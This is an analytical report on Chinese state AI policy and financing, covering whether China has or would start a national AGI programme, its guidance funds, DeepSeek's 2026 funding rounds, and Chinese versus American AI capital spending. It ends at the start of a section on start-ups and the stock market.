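# China's state AI programmes and the prospect of a Chinese national AGI effort in response to American progress

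## What the question asks and how China makes technology policy

The Chinese government has treated artificial intelligence (AI) as a national priority since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan. A large industry has grown up since then. At a briefing in early December 2026, the industry ministry put the industry's core at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion) and over 6,600 companies, according to *The core sector of China's AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026), a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. American companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars into data centres in the hope of building artificial general intelligence (AGI). This raises the question of whether China has a national AGI effort of its own, or would start one if the Americans pulled further ahead.

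AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, close to the wording in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Some definitions are stricter. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, by which it meant systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. Chinese officials write *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as either AGI or "general-purpose AI".

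Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and it is limited mainly by the supply of advanced chips. A frontier model is one whose general capability is at or near the highest available at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose developer releases the trained parameters for others to download, modify and run, often without the training data (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026).

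### Four tests for a national AGI programme

A country can spend heavily on AI without trying to build AGI, so the size of its spending is weak evidence of a national AGI programme. Such a programme has four defining features: AGI is its stated aim, one authority is responsible for it, the state has pooled compute and staff for it, and it has a dedicated budget.

China has run a similar effort before. In 1962 the Communist Party set up a Central Special Commission to run "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the project to build nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and satellites. *China’s Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes how China, then a poor country, reserved major funding for a handful of projects, put the Party's top leaders in direct charge of them and drew people and materials from across the state. An AGI effort built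 on that model would meet all four tests.

Current AI policy, by contrast, centres on the AI+ plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy, government and daily life. Its targets are for the use of AI. For instance, it aims for adoption of AI-driven devices and applications to exceed 90 percent by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Local Chinese governments establish dedicated AI departments*. China could meet that target with models well short of AGI.

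AGI appears in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national development plan for 2026–2030. The English version in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* includes the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" at the end of a sentence about multimodal models, agents and robots. A separate list of frontier science includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain research. The science chapters use their most forceful language, "unconventional measures" and "decisive breakthroughs", for computer chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other industrial inputs. AI comes in the next section, among the strategic frontiers. This wording presents AGI as something to explore, and it is hard to read it as the goal of an organised state effort. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) takes a stronger view of the record, holding that the AI+ plan tied AGI-linked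 targets to national modernisation goals.

China's AI programmes more clearly fail the test of having a single authority. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency, leads the AI+ plan, while other ministries handle science, industry and regulation. None has a public mandate to deliver AGI.

The five-year plan commits to "market-oriented" construction and operation of computing infrastructure, with the state buying computing services and encouraging leasing, and to a national network that monitors and schedules computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres. This is a form of pooling, but it serves thousands of users rather than a single training project. Two other items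 come closer to a national AGI effort, though neither amounts to a laboratory: feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, and a promised new way of organising algorithm research across fields. Companies that lead state research projects are also to get more freedom to choose their technical route and partners, which is close to the opposite of conscripting them.

The Chinese state can pool an input to AI on a national scale without aiming for AGI, as it is doing with data. In October 2026 Beijing launched China National Data Group, a central state-owned company, to consolidate national data resources and break down regional and industrial silos, as The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* reported. The company gathers data for sale and use across the economy.

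The remaining test is the budget, and the plan's AI chapters name no sum for AGI. State money reaches AI through procurement, tax relief, loans and investment funds, and most of it would be provided in the same way if the government had no interest in AGI. An industrial policy can therefore be very large and still fail every test. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also in the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the new five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. The increase is good evidence that AI matters to the leadership, but it provides almost no information about whether there is a programme to build AGI.

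Most of the arguments will be about programmes that meet only some of the criteria. In May 2021 an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Huawei and a development zone in the city of Wuhan announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to support AGI under Chinese control. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the immediate aim was to put AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. The scheme has a stated AGI aim, but it is municipal rather than national.

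### Three questions that people run together

The question "Will China race for AGI?" combines three questions, though much of the debate treats it as one. A person can consistently answer "probably yes" to one and "probably no" to another.

One is how likely a national AGI programme is at all, over some stated period. Another is how much American progress changes that likelihood. Call a marked and visible acceleration in American AI a surge. The effect of the surge is then

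P(programme | American surge) − P(programme | no surge)

where the bar means "given". The remaining question is whether a programme would be formidable, that is, able to match or overtake the leading American systems soon enough to affect the balance of power. The chance that China has a programme and that it is formidable is

P(programme) × P(formidable | programme)

Suppose, for illustration, that China has a 30 percent chance of launching a programme after an American surge and a 20 percent chance without one. The surge then adds 10 percentage points, and most of the risk would exist without it. Someone who argues that China may well launch a programme, and that American restraint would therefore prevent it, ignores the chance that China would launch one anyway.

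The subtraction measures the effect of American progress only if little else differs between the two cases. A surge in that progress might coincide with tighter chip controls or a crisis over Taiwan, either of which could by itself push Beijing towards a programme.

If a surge in American progress makes a Chinese programme more likely, it does not necessarily make a formidable one more likely, because the surge also raises the standard that the programme would have to meet. Suppose a surge raises the chance of a programme from 20 to 30 percent, but lowers the chance that such a programme would be formidable from 20 to 10 percent because the American systems are further ahead. The overall chance of a formidable programme then falls from 4 to 3 percent. Other numbers would reverse this result, for example if Chinese developers could copy American advances quickly.

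The product also leaves out the possibility that Chinese companies match the leading American systems without a national programme. An American official concerned with the balance of power would need to add it separately.

### Who decides

China has a state hierarchy and a Party hierarchy, and the Party controls both. Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, has the final say. He sits on the Politburo and on the smaller Politburo Standing Committee, which ranks above it.

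Since 2023 the body most relevant to an AGI programme has been the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party organ that replaced four groups within the government. Its duties include choosing national strategic research tasks and major projects, and coordinating the national laboratories. According to Cheung, the science ministry serves as the commission's permanent office and does the detailed drafting of a major strategy. The commission brokers agreement among rival agencies, the Standing Committee approves the result, and the Party's Central Committee formally assents. If Beijing decided on an AGI programme, this would be the natural route for it.

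The commission's director is Ding Xuexiang, Xi's former chief of staff and a member of the Standing Committee. The South China Morning Post noted in 2023 that his two predecessors in charge of technology policy were not on that committee. Science policy has therefore moved closer to the top leadership, which makes a large programme easier to order but is not evidence that anyone has ordered one.

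The State Council issues the major development plans, including those of 2017 and 2025. The ministries below it write most of the rules and run the schemes. According to Sheehan's 2026 guide to this bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, the NDRC coordinates AI policy across the government; the Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on long-term issues and funds major national projects; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses and standards; and the Cyberspace Administration regulates AI.

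This division has shifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names the science ministry as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020. According to Sheehan, the top leaders gave the NDRC its coordinating role after ChatGPT appeared and the gap with the United States alarmed them. So the leadership can move responsibility for AI to a different agency when its view of the problem changes, and it has done so at least once without announcing it.

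Academics, think tanks, companies and journalists also signal and shape AI rules before ministries issue them, according to an essay published by CIRSD, a foreign-policy research centre.

Provinces and cities carry out most of what the centre decides. Provinces submit their development plans to the national planning authorities, who check that they fit the national plan. The five-year plan contains both binding and indicative tasks. The centre assigns responsibility for binding tasks, such as environmental protection. For indicative tasks, which include industrial development, the government promises a favourable policy and legal environment and leaves much to local officials and companies.

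Local officials tend to respond with enthusiasm. Schaefer writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments have raced in recent years to build data centres to hit digital targets, often with little regard for electricity supply or actual demand, and that the new plan is partly an attempt to rein them in. In December 2025 a district of Guangzhou opened an AI development bureau, whose representative spoke of fixing "fragmented management" and "scattered resources". Reuters' *Inside China’s drive to build an AI-native generation* found in November 2026 that nearly half of China's provinces and municipalities have issued binding plans for AI education, and Shanghai requires at least 30 hours of AI teaching a year in each grade.

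A good part of this activity is many local governments competing to act on the same signal from Beijing, though from a distance it can look like a single plan. A count of local AGI schemes mostly measures how local officials have interpreted that signal.

### How much a text proves

Outsiders know Chinese policy mainly through documents, and these differ a great deal in authority. The table gives a rough order, highest first.

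| Text | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo readout (the official summary of a meeting) | Xi and the top leadership | Priorities at the top, in a few guarded sentences |
| Five-year plan | The Party's Central Committee, then the national legislature | Priorities for five years, among hundreds of others |
| State Council opinion | The cabinet, addressing all ministries and provinces | Goals, deadlines and a division of labour |
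| Ministry notice | One ministry or several | Concrete rules or projects in a narrow field |
| Article in a Party journal | Its author, from Xi down to a junior official | Doctrine if Xi wrote it, otherwise an approved view |
| Adviser's article | The adviser | What people near power are discussing |

How much a statement reveals about policy depends on its purpose and audience as well as the rank of whoever issued it. In April 2025 Xi used a Politburo study session on AI to demand an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of hardware and software, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. This is strong evidence that he wants self-reliance, but a study session is a lecture with remarks by Xi, and it allocates no money. His speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was meant for a different audience. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global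 AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026), he spoke mostly about international cooperation and announced a new world organisation for it. A text addressed to Chinese ministries is better evidence of domestic research priorities.

Comparing texts of similar rank also helps. Johanna Costigan, another DigiChina contributor, notes that general-purpose AI appears in the five-year plan but not in the government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year. She infers that officials regard it as a longer-term pursuit. The inference is reasonable, though one omission is thin evidence. A newly published text may also reflect an old decision. The Party journal *Qiushi*, for example, printed Xi's 2024 speech on becoming a science power only at the end of March 2025.

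The Carnegie Endowment (2023) describes two common mistakes among foreign readers of China's AI regulations. Some dismiss the regulations as meaningless because the Party can ignore its own rules, and others use them merely to support their side in a political fight at home. Readers can easily make the same mistakes with documents about AGI.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Party set up the Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023, but the public learned who led it only in June 2024, as South China Morning Post's *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology body* reported. There was no official notice of its first meeting, and foreign analysts learned how often it met from a report by Beijing's municipal science authority. According to Cheung, most of its members and the work of its "special groups" remain undisclosed. The science minister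 has said that the commission approved several major national projects, but Cheung, writing in late 2025, could find only one that the government had announced, on deep-earth and mineral resources. The NDRC's role as AI coordinator has never become official, and Sheehan cautions that parts of his map are informed speculation.

The lack of an announced AGI programme is therefore weak evidence that none exists. But some of the four marks would be harder to hide than others. The Party could keep an aim, a responsible official and a budget line secret for years. Moving a large share of the country's best chips and several companies' leading researchers into one project would be much harder to hide, because suppliers, rivals and the researchers' colleagues would notice.

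## How the Chinese state pays for AI

The Chinese state funds AI as a shareholder, lender, customer and owner of laboratories. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) traces this funding through every layer of the industry, from chips and data centres to models, robots and software. It attributes most of the sector's growth to private companies and sees state money as a help to firms that were already strong. It expects China to stay at least a close second to the United States.

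Published figures for this support are hard to compare because they measure different things. A fund's target is the sum its founders hope to raise, and its committed capital is what its backers have promised. Some of the promised money reaches companies years later, and some may never reach them. Fund sizes are also totals that build up over time, while procurement and research spending are annual amounts. The fund sizes in the table come from Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, the loan figure from the DigiChina forum, and the last two figures from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024).

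| Channel | Who provides or set up the money | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds, all sectors | Central and local governments, state companies, state banks | 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion), end of 2024 | Stock of promised capital |
| National chip fund, third phase | Finance ministry and state lenders | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), 2024 | Announced size |
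| National AI fund | Industry and finance ministries | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), January 2025 | Announced size, partly carved out of the chip fund |
| National venture capital guidance fund | NDRC and finance ministry | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), 2025 | Announced size |
| Loans to small and medium technology firms | Banks | 3.63 trillion yuan, end of 2025 | Stock of loans, all technologies |
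| Government purchases of AI | Government agencies | $5.6 billion a year | Annual flow |
| State funds' investments in AI firms | Central and local guidance funds | $184 billion, 2000–2023 | Stock traced to companies |

### Guidance funds and their terms

A guidance fund is a state-sponsored investment fund that buys stakes in companies and tries to draw in other investors. According to Beraja and colleagues, a government agency usually runs the fund, makes the investment decisions and keeps a veto. The government's contribution comes from tax revenue and land sales. The other investors' money is called "social capital", but these investors are often state-owned companies or state banks. The outside money a fund reports attracting may therefore come from another part of the state.

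The 7.7 trillion yuan in the table is the total for 2,178 funds. Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explains that it counts registered capital rather than money paid in, and that it includes funds for public infrastructure. Excluding the infrastructure funds, 2,023 funds had commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan against a combined target of 10.39 trillion. The announced targets are therefore about 60 percent higher than the commitments, and most of the committed money is for sectors other than AI.

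State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 percent of the committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 percent in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). Part of this rise comes from other investors leaving. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, and that Beijing's crackdown on technology companies and tighter financial rules weakened private Chinese investors over the same years. The state's share of a shrinking market can rise even if its spending falls, so the share is poor evidence of how much the state is spending.

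The terms of the funding matter as much as the amounts. Managers of national funds rarely pick companies. They pass the money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds, often run by private investors, and conditions accumulate at successive levels. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results they can show before they move. Many require a company to bring some of its business or capital back to the local economy. Private investors write redemption clauses into more than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals, which oblige the company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. In about two-thirds of cases, Wang writes, the founder is personally liable.

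The funds have nominal lives of 15 to 20 years, but by the time their money reaches a company, the investors closest to that company often want returns within three to five years. That schedule suits a company with a robot to sell much better than a laboratory that wants to spend heavily for a decade on research that may fail, which is roughly what backers of an AGI project would have to fund.

### The three national funds

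The oldest of the national funds, known as the "Big Fund", invests in semiconductors. Its chief backers when it started in 2014 were the finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank. The first phase had 138.7 billion yuan and bought stakes in the chipmaker SMIC, the memory maker YMTC and suppliers of equipment and materials. The second phase, in 2019, had 204 billion yuan. The third, in 2024, is larger than the first two together, and its aims include raising the output of AI chips and the machines that make them.

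Wang notes that the third phase is roughly equal to the $52.7 billion that Congress appropriated for semiconductors in the 2022 CHIPS Act. The comparison is loose, because the American money consisted of grants and tax credits while the Chinese fund buys shares. A government that buys shares may recover its money or make a profit, so the size of the subsidy only becomes clear when it sells them.

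The national AI fund was set up in January 2025 and is run by a state-backed manager in Shanghai. It is meant to invest in young companies across the supply chain, including computing power, data, autonomous vehicles and "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Some of its 60 billion yuan comes from the chip fund's 344 billion yuan third phase, so adding the two figures counts some of the money twice.

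The third fund, the venture capital guidance fund, followed within the year. It has three regional funds beneath it, for the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta, each registered at roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan. These invest in smaller funds. The government hopes the whole structure will mobilise a trillion yuan over its lifetime. The same yuan could be counted in the national fund's total, a regional fund's total and the trillion. By the time Wang wrote, the regional funds had signed just over 25 deals in chips, quantum technology, biopharmaceuticals, AI and other priority sectors.

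None of the three funds has a mandate to build AGI, and only one is solely for AI. Their announced sizes total about 500 billion yuan, not adjusted for the overlap, and the funds will invest this money over many years in many companies.

### Loans, cheap computing and government contracts

Bank lending is far larger than the national funds, but it is the least specific to AI. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes in the DigiChina forum that major Chinese banks began to increase lending to technology firms in March 2026, with some aiming to grow loans to innovative companies by around 30 percent. The 3.63 trillion yuan in loans outstanding at the end of 2025 covers small and medium firms in every technology. Because borrowers have to repay the loans, the state contributes only the discount or extra risk its banks accept, which is a small fraction of the total.

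Compute vouchers, which cover part of what a company pays to rent computing power, are closer to a direct subsidy. RAND lists them among the tools that apply to every layer of the industry. They help most when a young company cannot afford its own data centre. But American export controls limit the supply of advanced chips, so vouchers mainly affect which companies use the chips in China and do little to increase the number of chips there.

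Help with electricity has the same limit. Under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" plan, Beijing has tried to steer heavy computing to western provinces, where power is cheaper. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, it also promises to plan green electricity and data centres together, and aims to lower the cost of computing for smaller firms. Cheap power can make an inefficient domestic chip less expensive to run, but it matters less to a developer that cannot get enough chips of any kind.

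Government contracts bring companies revenue, which investment cannot replace. Beraja and colleagues put Chinese government purchases of AI, across all applications, at $5.6 billion a year. They cite earlier research by three of the same economists, which found that government purchases of facial recognition systems stimulated innovation. RAND's map of the industry shows local procurement beside drones and "smart cities", the systems that cities use to monitor and manage traffic, services and public space. A company that pursues these contracts will develop what city governments want to buy, such as surveillance and traffic management systems, which need capable AI but not AGI.

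### Public laboratories and the computing network

The state also employs researchers directly. RAND lists the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of AI, which built the WuDao family of models, among China's public research bodies. Beijing also backs an institute devoted to AGI. Local governments from Shanghai to Shenzhen have set up laboratories and pilot zones, and the National Natural Science Foundation and the provinces fund research projects. Of the state's funding channels, this one is closest in form to a national AGI laboratory because the state pays the staff and can set the agenda, but the money and researchers are spread over several cities and institutions.

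Research spending is harder to establish than the size of a fund. Beraja and colleagues cite an estimate that the government spent up to $10 billion on AI research and development in 2018. The estimate comes from a 2019 paper by two CSET researchers, who called their findings provisional, and it is of little use for judging spending in 2026.

The national computing network adds capacity mainly by making better use of existing computing power. Kendra Schaefer explains in the DigiChina forum that there is much room for improvement because government agencies and state companies have long preferred to run their own machines. A state-backed think tank puts China's use of cloud services at about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. As a result, many small data centres compete for the same scarce AI chips and use them less efficiently than a large cloud company would. The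 new plan is meant to move these users onto public clouds such as those of Alibaba and Huawei. If it succeeds, private companies will control more of the country's pooled computing power.

### Where the $184 billion estimate comes from

Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have made the most careful attempt to trace state money to AI companies. They combined two commercial databases of Chinese investment deals with Tianyancha, a company registration database with more than 80 million entries. From these they identified 1,863 government funds with total capital of $912 billion by the second quarter of 2023.

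By value, 73 percent of the government funds' investments went into other funds rather than straight to companies. The economists therefore traced each investment through up to four layers of shareholdings, stopping when they reached a firm that produced goods or services. This let them link more than 90 percent of the money to such firms.

To identify AI firms, they then searched the business descriptions in the registration records for 13 terms, and about 1.4 million firms matched at least one. The terms include "machine learning" and "neural networks", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". Government funds had invested a total of $184 billion in 9,623 of these firms, fewer than 1%, through more than 20,000 transactions. The summary in Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* describes the money as going to 1.4 million AI-related firms, but that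 is the number of firms that matched the search.

The $184 billion is an upper-end figure for what most people would call AI, because the search terms are broad enough that they would include a maker of factory automation. The average investment was about $19 million per firm, far below the cost of developing a frontier model in 2026. The total also covers 24 years. The study shows steady growth since 2015, and even if all the money had been invested between 2015 and 2023, the average would have been about $20 billion a year.

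The OECD puts venture capital investment in AI firms in 2025 at $13.9 billion in China and $194 billion in the United States. American firms raised more in that one year than Chinese state funds invested over the whole study period. The two sources define AI firms and investments differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for definitions alone to explain.

The economists also found that government funds picked weaker firms, judged by the number of major AI software products each firm had made. At the time of investment, firms with private backing had produced three times as much software as firms with government backing. Government funds were also spread more evenly across the country, including poorer inland provinces that private investors largely ignored.

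The firms that government funds chose then increased their software output around 500 percent by the end of 2023. Privately backed firms grew more slowly, but they had started from a higher base and still produced more in total. The paper treats the growth as evidence against the idea that the funds merely waste money or reward connections. That is a fair reading, but a count of software products doesn't measure their quality or show whether anyone bought them.

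Of the 4,115 firms with both government and private backing, about 71 percent received government investment first. Private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen a firm directly than when the government money had arrived through another fund. The economists infer that private investors value the government's choice as a signal, perhaps because it shows which firms fit official policy. They acknowledge that the deal databases over-represent prominent and successful investments and that the paper does not establish what caused these patterns. They also say it remains uncertain whether the returns justify the cost.

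The way the Chinese state distributed its AI investments is better evidence about a national AGI programme than the total it invested. Up to 2023, AI firms made up 23 percent of government funds' investments by value and 21 percent of private funds' investments, but government funds spread their money more widely. A government pooling resources for AGI would have put very large sums into a few strong laboratories. The data end too early to show whether this pattern changed after ChatGPT's release.

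### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, took no outside money until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, held nearly 90 percent of the company and says that its goal is AGI.

In April 2026, DeepSeek's first outside funding round was under discussion at a minimum of $300 million and a valuation of $10 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). Liang was still presenting his plans to investors in May, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Li's *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (2026) reports that the round had closed by 17 June at more than 50 billion yuan.

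The second round followed in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* named the participants, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relayed the figures in Chinese. DeepSeek has not published the terms, but company records allow an independent check. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the partnership that holds the new investors' money owns 17.3 percent of a company worth about 615.5 billion yuan. That implies an investment of about 106 billion yuan, very close to the reported total.

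| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | By 17 June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Amount | More than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) |
| Valuation | More than $50 billion | About $91.7 billion |
| National AI fund's investment | About 1 billion yuan | About 1 billion yuan |
| State investors' share of the money raised | About 2% | About 27% |

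State investors supplied 2 percent of the money DeepSeek raised in its first round and 27 percent in its second. Their share of the 105.5 billion yuan second round was about 28.5 billion, which would buy about 4.6 percent of the company at the new valuation. Adding the small stake from the first round brings the state's holding to about 5 percent. Over the two rounds together, state investors supplied about 19 percent of the money and technology companies about 42 percent.

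The figure also depends on which investors count as part of the state. The national AI fund invested the same amount both times, so the increase came from state-owned businesses, including China Mobile, China Telecom, Citic Securities and the insurer China Life. Eastmoney classes SMIC and the memory maker CXMT as industrial investors, although state funds have backed both. A broader definition of the state would give a share above 27 percent.

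Liang designed DeepSeek's first funding round to keep control of the company. All investors but the national AI fund put their money into a partnership that he manages, gave up their votes and agreed to hold their stakes for five years unless DeepSeek lists earlier. The fund invested directly, has voting rights and may sell at any time, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which summarised a report that Reuters could not independently verify. Tencent did not get these terms, although it invested ten times as much as the fund.

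In practice the privilege is small, because $150 million buys only about 0.3 percent of a company worth more than $50 billion. Unless the fund also negotiated a veto or a board seat, it can vote and ask questions as a shareholder but cannot decide anything. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reported that the fund's initial plans at one point included leading the round, but it did not get that role. Liang made the largest contribution, about 20 billion yuan. In the second round the new investors again invested through a partnership, but it is not known whether they gave up their votes.

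Most Chinese companies are less able to refuse. Wang describes government fund managers who insist on approving every decision of the funds they invest in, or who choose the companies themselves. DeepSeek could set its own terms because so many investors wanted a share. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports that the company raised its target for the second round at least twice, from 50 to 80 billion yuan and then to about 100 billion. Eastmoney attributes the larger sum to rising prices for Nvidia's best chips and worry that an AI bubble might burst.

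DeepSeek is still not independent of the government, because Beijing can regulate companies in which it has no stake. For example, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the Party wanted to direct DeepSeek's research, it would probably use its legal and political power, and a 5 percent shareholding would add little.

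The same House report claims that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with the help of state funds, state shareholders and subsidised computing. DeepSeek's case supports a weaker version of this claim. State money helped, but it was a minority of what the company raised, and private investors had already supplied almost all of the first round. State money could matter far more to a company less popular with investors.

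The national AI fund has put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek, roughly 3 percent of the fund's announced size. Its entire 60 billion yuan would have covered less than two-fifths of what DeepSeek raised in 2026. DeepSeek's second round alone was larger than the OECD's figure for all venture capital investment in Chinese AI firms in 2025. The resources for a large AGI effort may therefore be gathering in China, but in this case a private founder is raising them, mostly from private investors.

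### Idle data centres and duplicated projects

Private investors and founders follow Beijing's signals much as local governments do, and Wang calls the result institutionalised herding. Companies and local governments proposed more than 500 data centre projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside the western provinces Beijing intended for heavy computing. Many facilities have since stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

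The same thing happened with models and robots. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, about 40 percent of the world's total, and many were nearly identical. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called this a significant waste of resources, especially computing power. After the industry ministry published guidelines on humanoid robots in November 2023, more than 150 manufacturers entered the market within two years. Chinese startups in embodied intelligence raised about 50 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, almost as much as the entire national AI fund.

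The number of Chinese AI companies that have closed is weaker evidence of waste than it looks. Wang reports that about 80,000 dissolved or deregistered over two years, but 1.4 million firms matched the broad definition that Beraja and colleagues used. If the two counts are at all comparable, about 6 percent of AI firms closed in two years, which would be unremarkable for young companies.

Wang's main argument is that company-level waste can still serve the state's purpose. China had about 500 electric-vehicle ventures between 2015 and 2019, and roughly 400 closed after subsidies began to fall in 2020. The survivors' cars had become cheap enough to compete abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Competition among AI developers has likewise cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90 percent.

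This defence works better for spreading AI through the economy than for reaching AGI. Low prices and many suppliers help a factory or hospital that wants to use a model. But a frontier model requires many advanced chips in one place, and chips in half-empty local data centres are unavailable for that effort. RAND, which otherwise expects Chinese industrial policy to help the country's AI companies, singles out the inefficient allocation of AI chips as wasteful. The electric-car comparison is also weaker for AGI, because no foreign government was restricting China's supply of batteries.

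Beijing has recognised the problem. The five-year plan tries to rein in local data centre building, and the NDRC has told local governments to avoid duplicate investment and has tightened approval for new projects. The Politburo has also launched a campaign against *neijuan*, or "involution", meaning competition so intense that nobody profits. Wang finds no meaningful results from the campaign so far. Many observers she cites doubt that the state will press it hard, because overcapacity lowers prices and speeds up AI adoption, which Beijing wants.

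## How Chinese AI companies are financed

Private companies do most of China's AI development, and their sources of money depend on what else they sell. The large internet platforms Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance pay for AI partly from their profits on online shopping, advertising and games. Huawei, which is not publicly listed, relies on borrowing and on earnings from phones, network equipment and AI chips. The specialist developers Zhipu (Z.ai outside China), Moonshot, MiniMax and DeepSeek have no older business of that size and depend mainly on investors.

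The platform companies Tencent and Alibaba also fund start-ups that compete with their own AI models. WireScreen (2026) found that Tencent has invested in all five of the leading AI start-ups and Alibaba in three. Alibaba is also the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6 percent. Some of the start-ups' venture capital therefore comes from the platforms' profits, so a bad year for shopping and advertising would hurt the start-ups too.

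Foreign money used to matter more. Firms such as IDG and Goldman Sachs financed Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in their early years. According to Wang, many foreign investors cut back or left after President Biden's August 2023 order restricting American investment in Chinese AI, well before the restrictions took effect in January 2025.

### Capital spending by the large companies

The fullest account of Chinese companies' AI spending is *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group. It estimates their capital spending on AI infrastructure at 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, about double the 2025 level, and forecasts more than 1.2 trillion yuan ($193 billion) in 2027. ByteDance accounts for the largest part of the 2026 increase.

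Rhodium compares this with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. The rating agency Moody's made a similar comparison in the same month, using total capital spending for both countries (Caixin Global, 2026). A team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, argues that such comparisons exaggerate the gap and prefers a broader measure that also includes the cost of training and running models (The Korea Times, *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*, 2026).

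| Estimate for 2026 | What it counts | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group | AI infrastructure (US: data centres) | $139 billion | About $800 billion | 17% |
| Moody's, in Caixin Global | All capital spending by leading technology companies | About $140 billion | Over $785 billion | 18% |
| Think tank, in The Korea Times | Capital spending by major technology companies | Not given | Not given | About 12% |
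| Think tank, in The Korea Times | All AI-related spending | $220 billion | $840 billion | 26% |

The 26 percent figure is probably too high. The Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models, but the American total may leave out most of these costs, since it is only slightly above other estimates of American capital spending alone. A figure of 15 to 20 percent is a better estimate. Moody's expects the Chinese companies to spend about $165 billion in 2027 and the American companies close to $1 trillion, which would leave the ratio much the same but widen the gap in dollars.

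The platforms can no longer cover this spending from their own earnings. Rhodium Group calculates that the combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu (the cash left after running their businesses and making investments) fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Tencent also made about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, which are not included in its capital spending of 59 billion.

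Free cash flow has also fallen at American companies. At Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, it went from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They borrowed to make up the difference, raising a net $163 billion in those six months, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese companies have so far relied on bank loans and share sales instead. Because the Chinese platforms have hardly used bonds to fund AI, they could still raise money that way, so half a year of negative cash flow is a warning sign but doesn't mean they are close to running out. The greater worry is that their profits depend on spending by Chinese households, which is slowing.

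### Start-ups and the stock market

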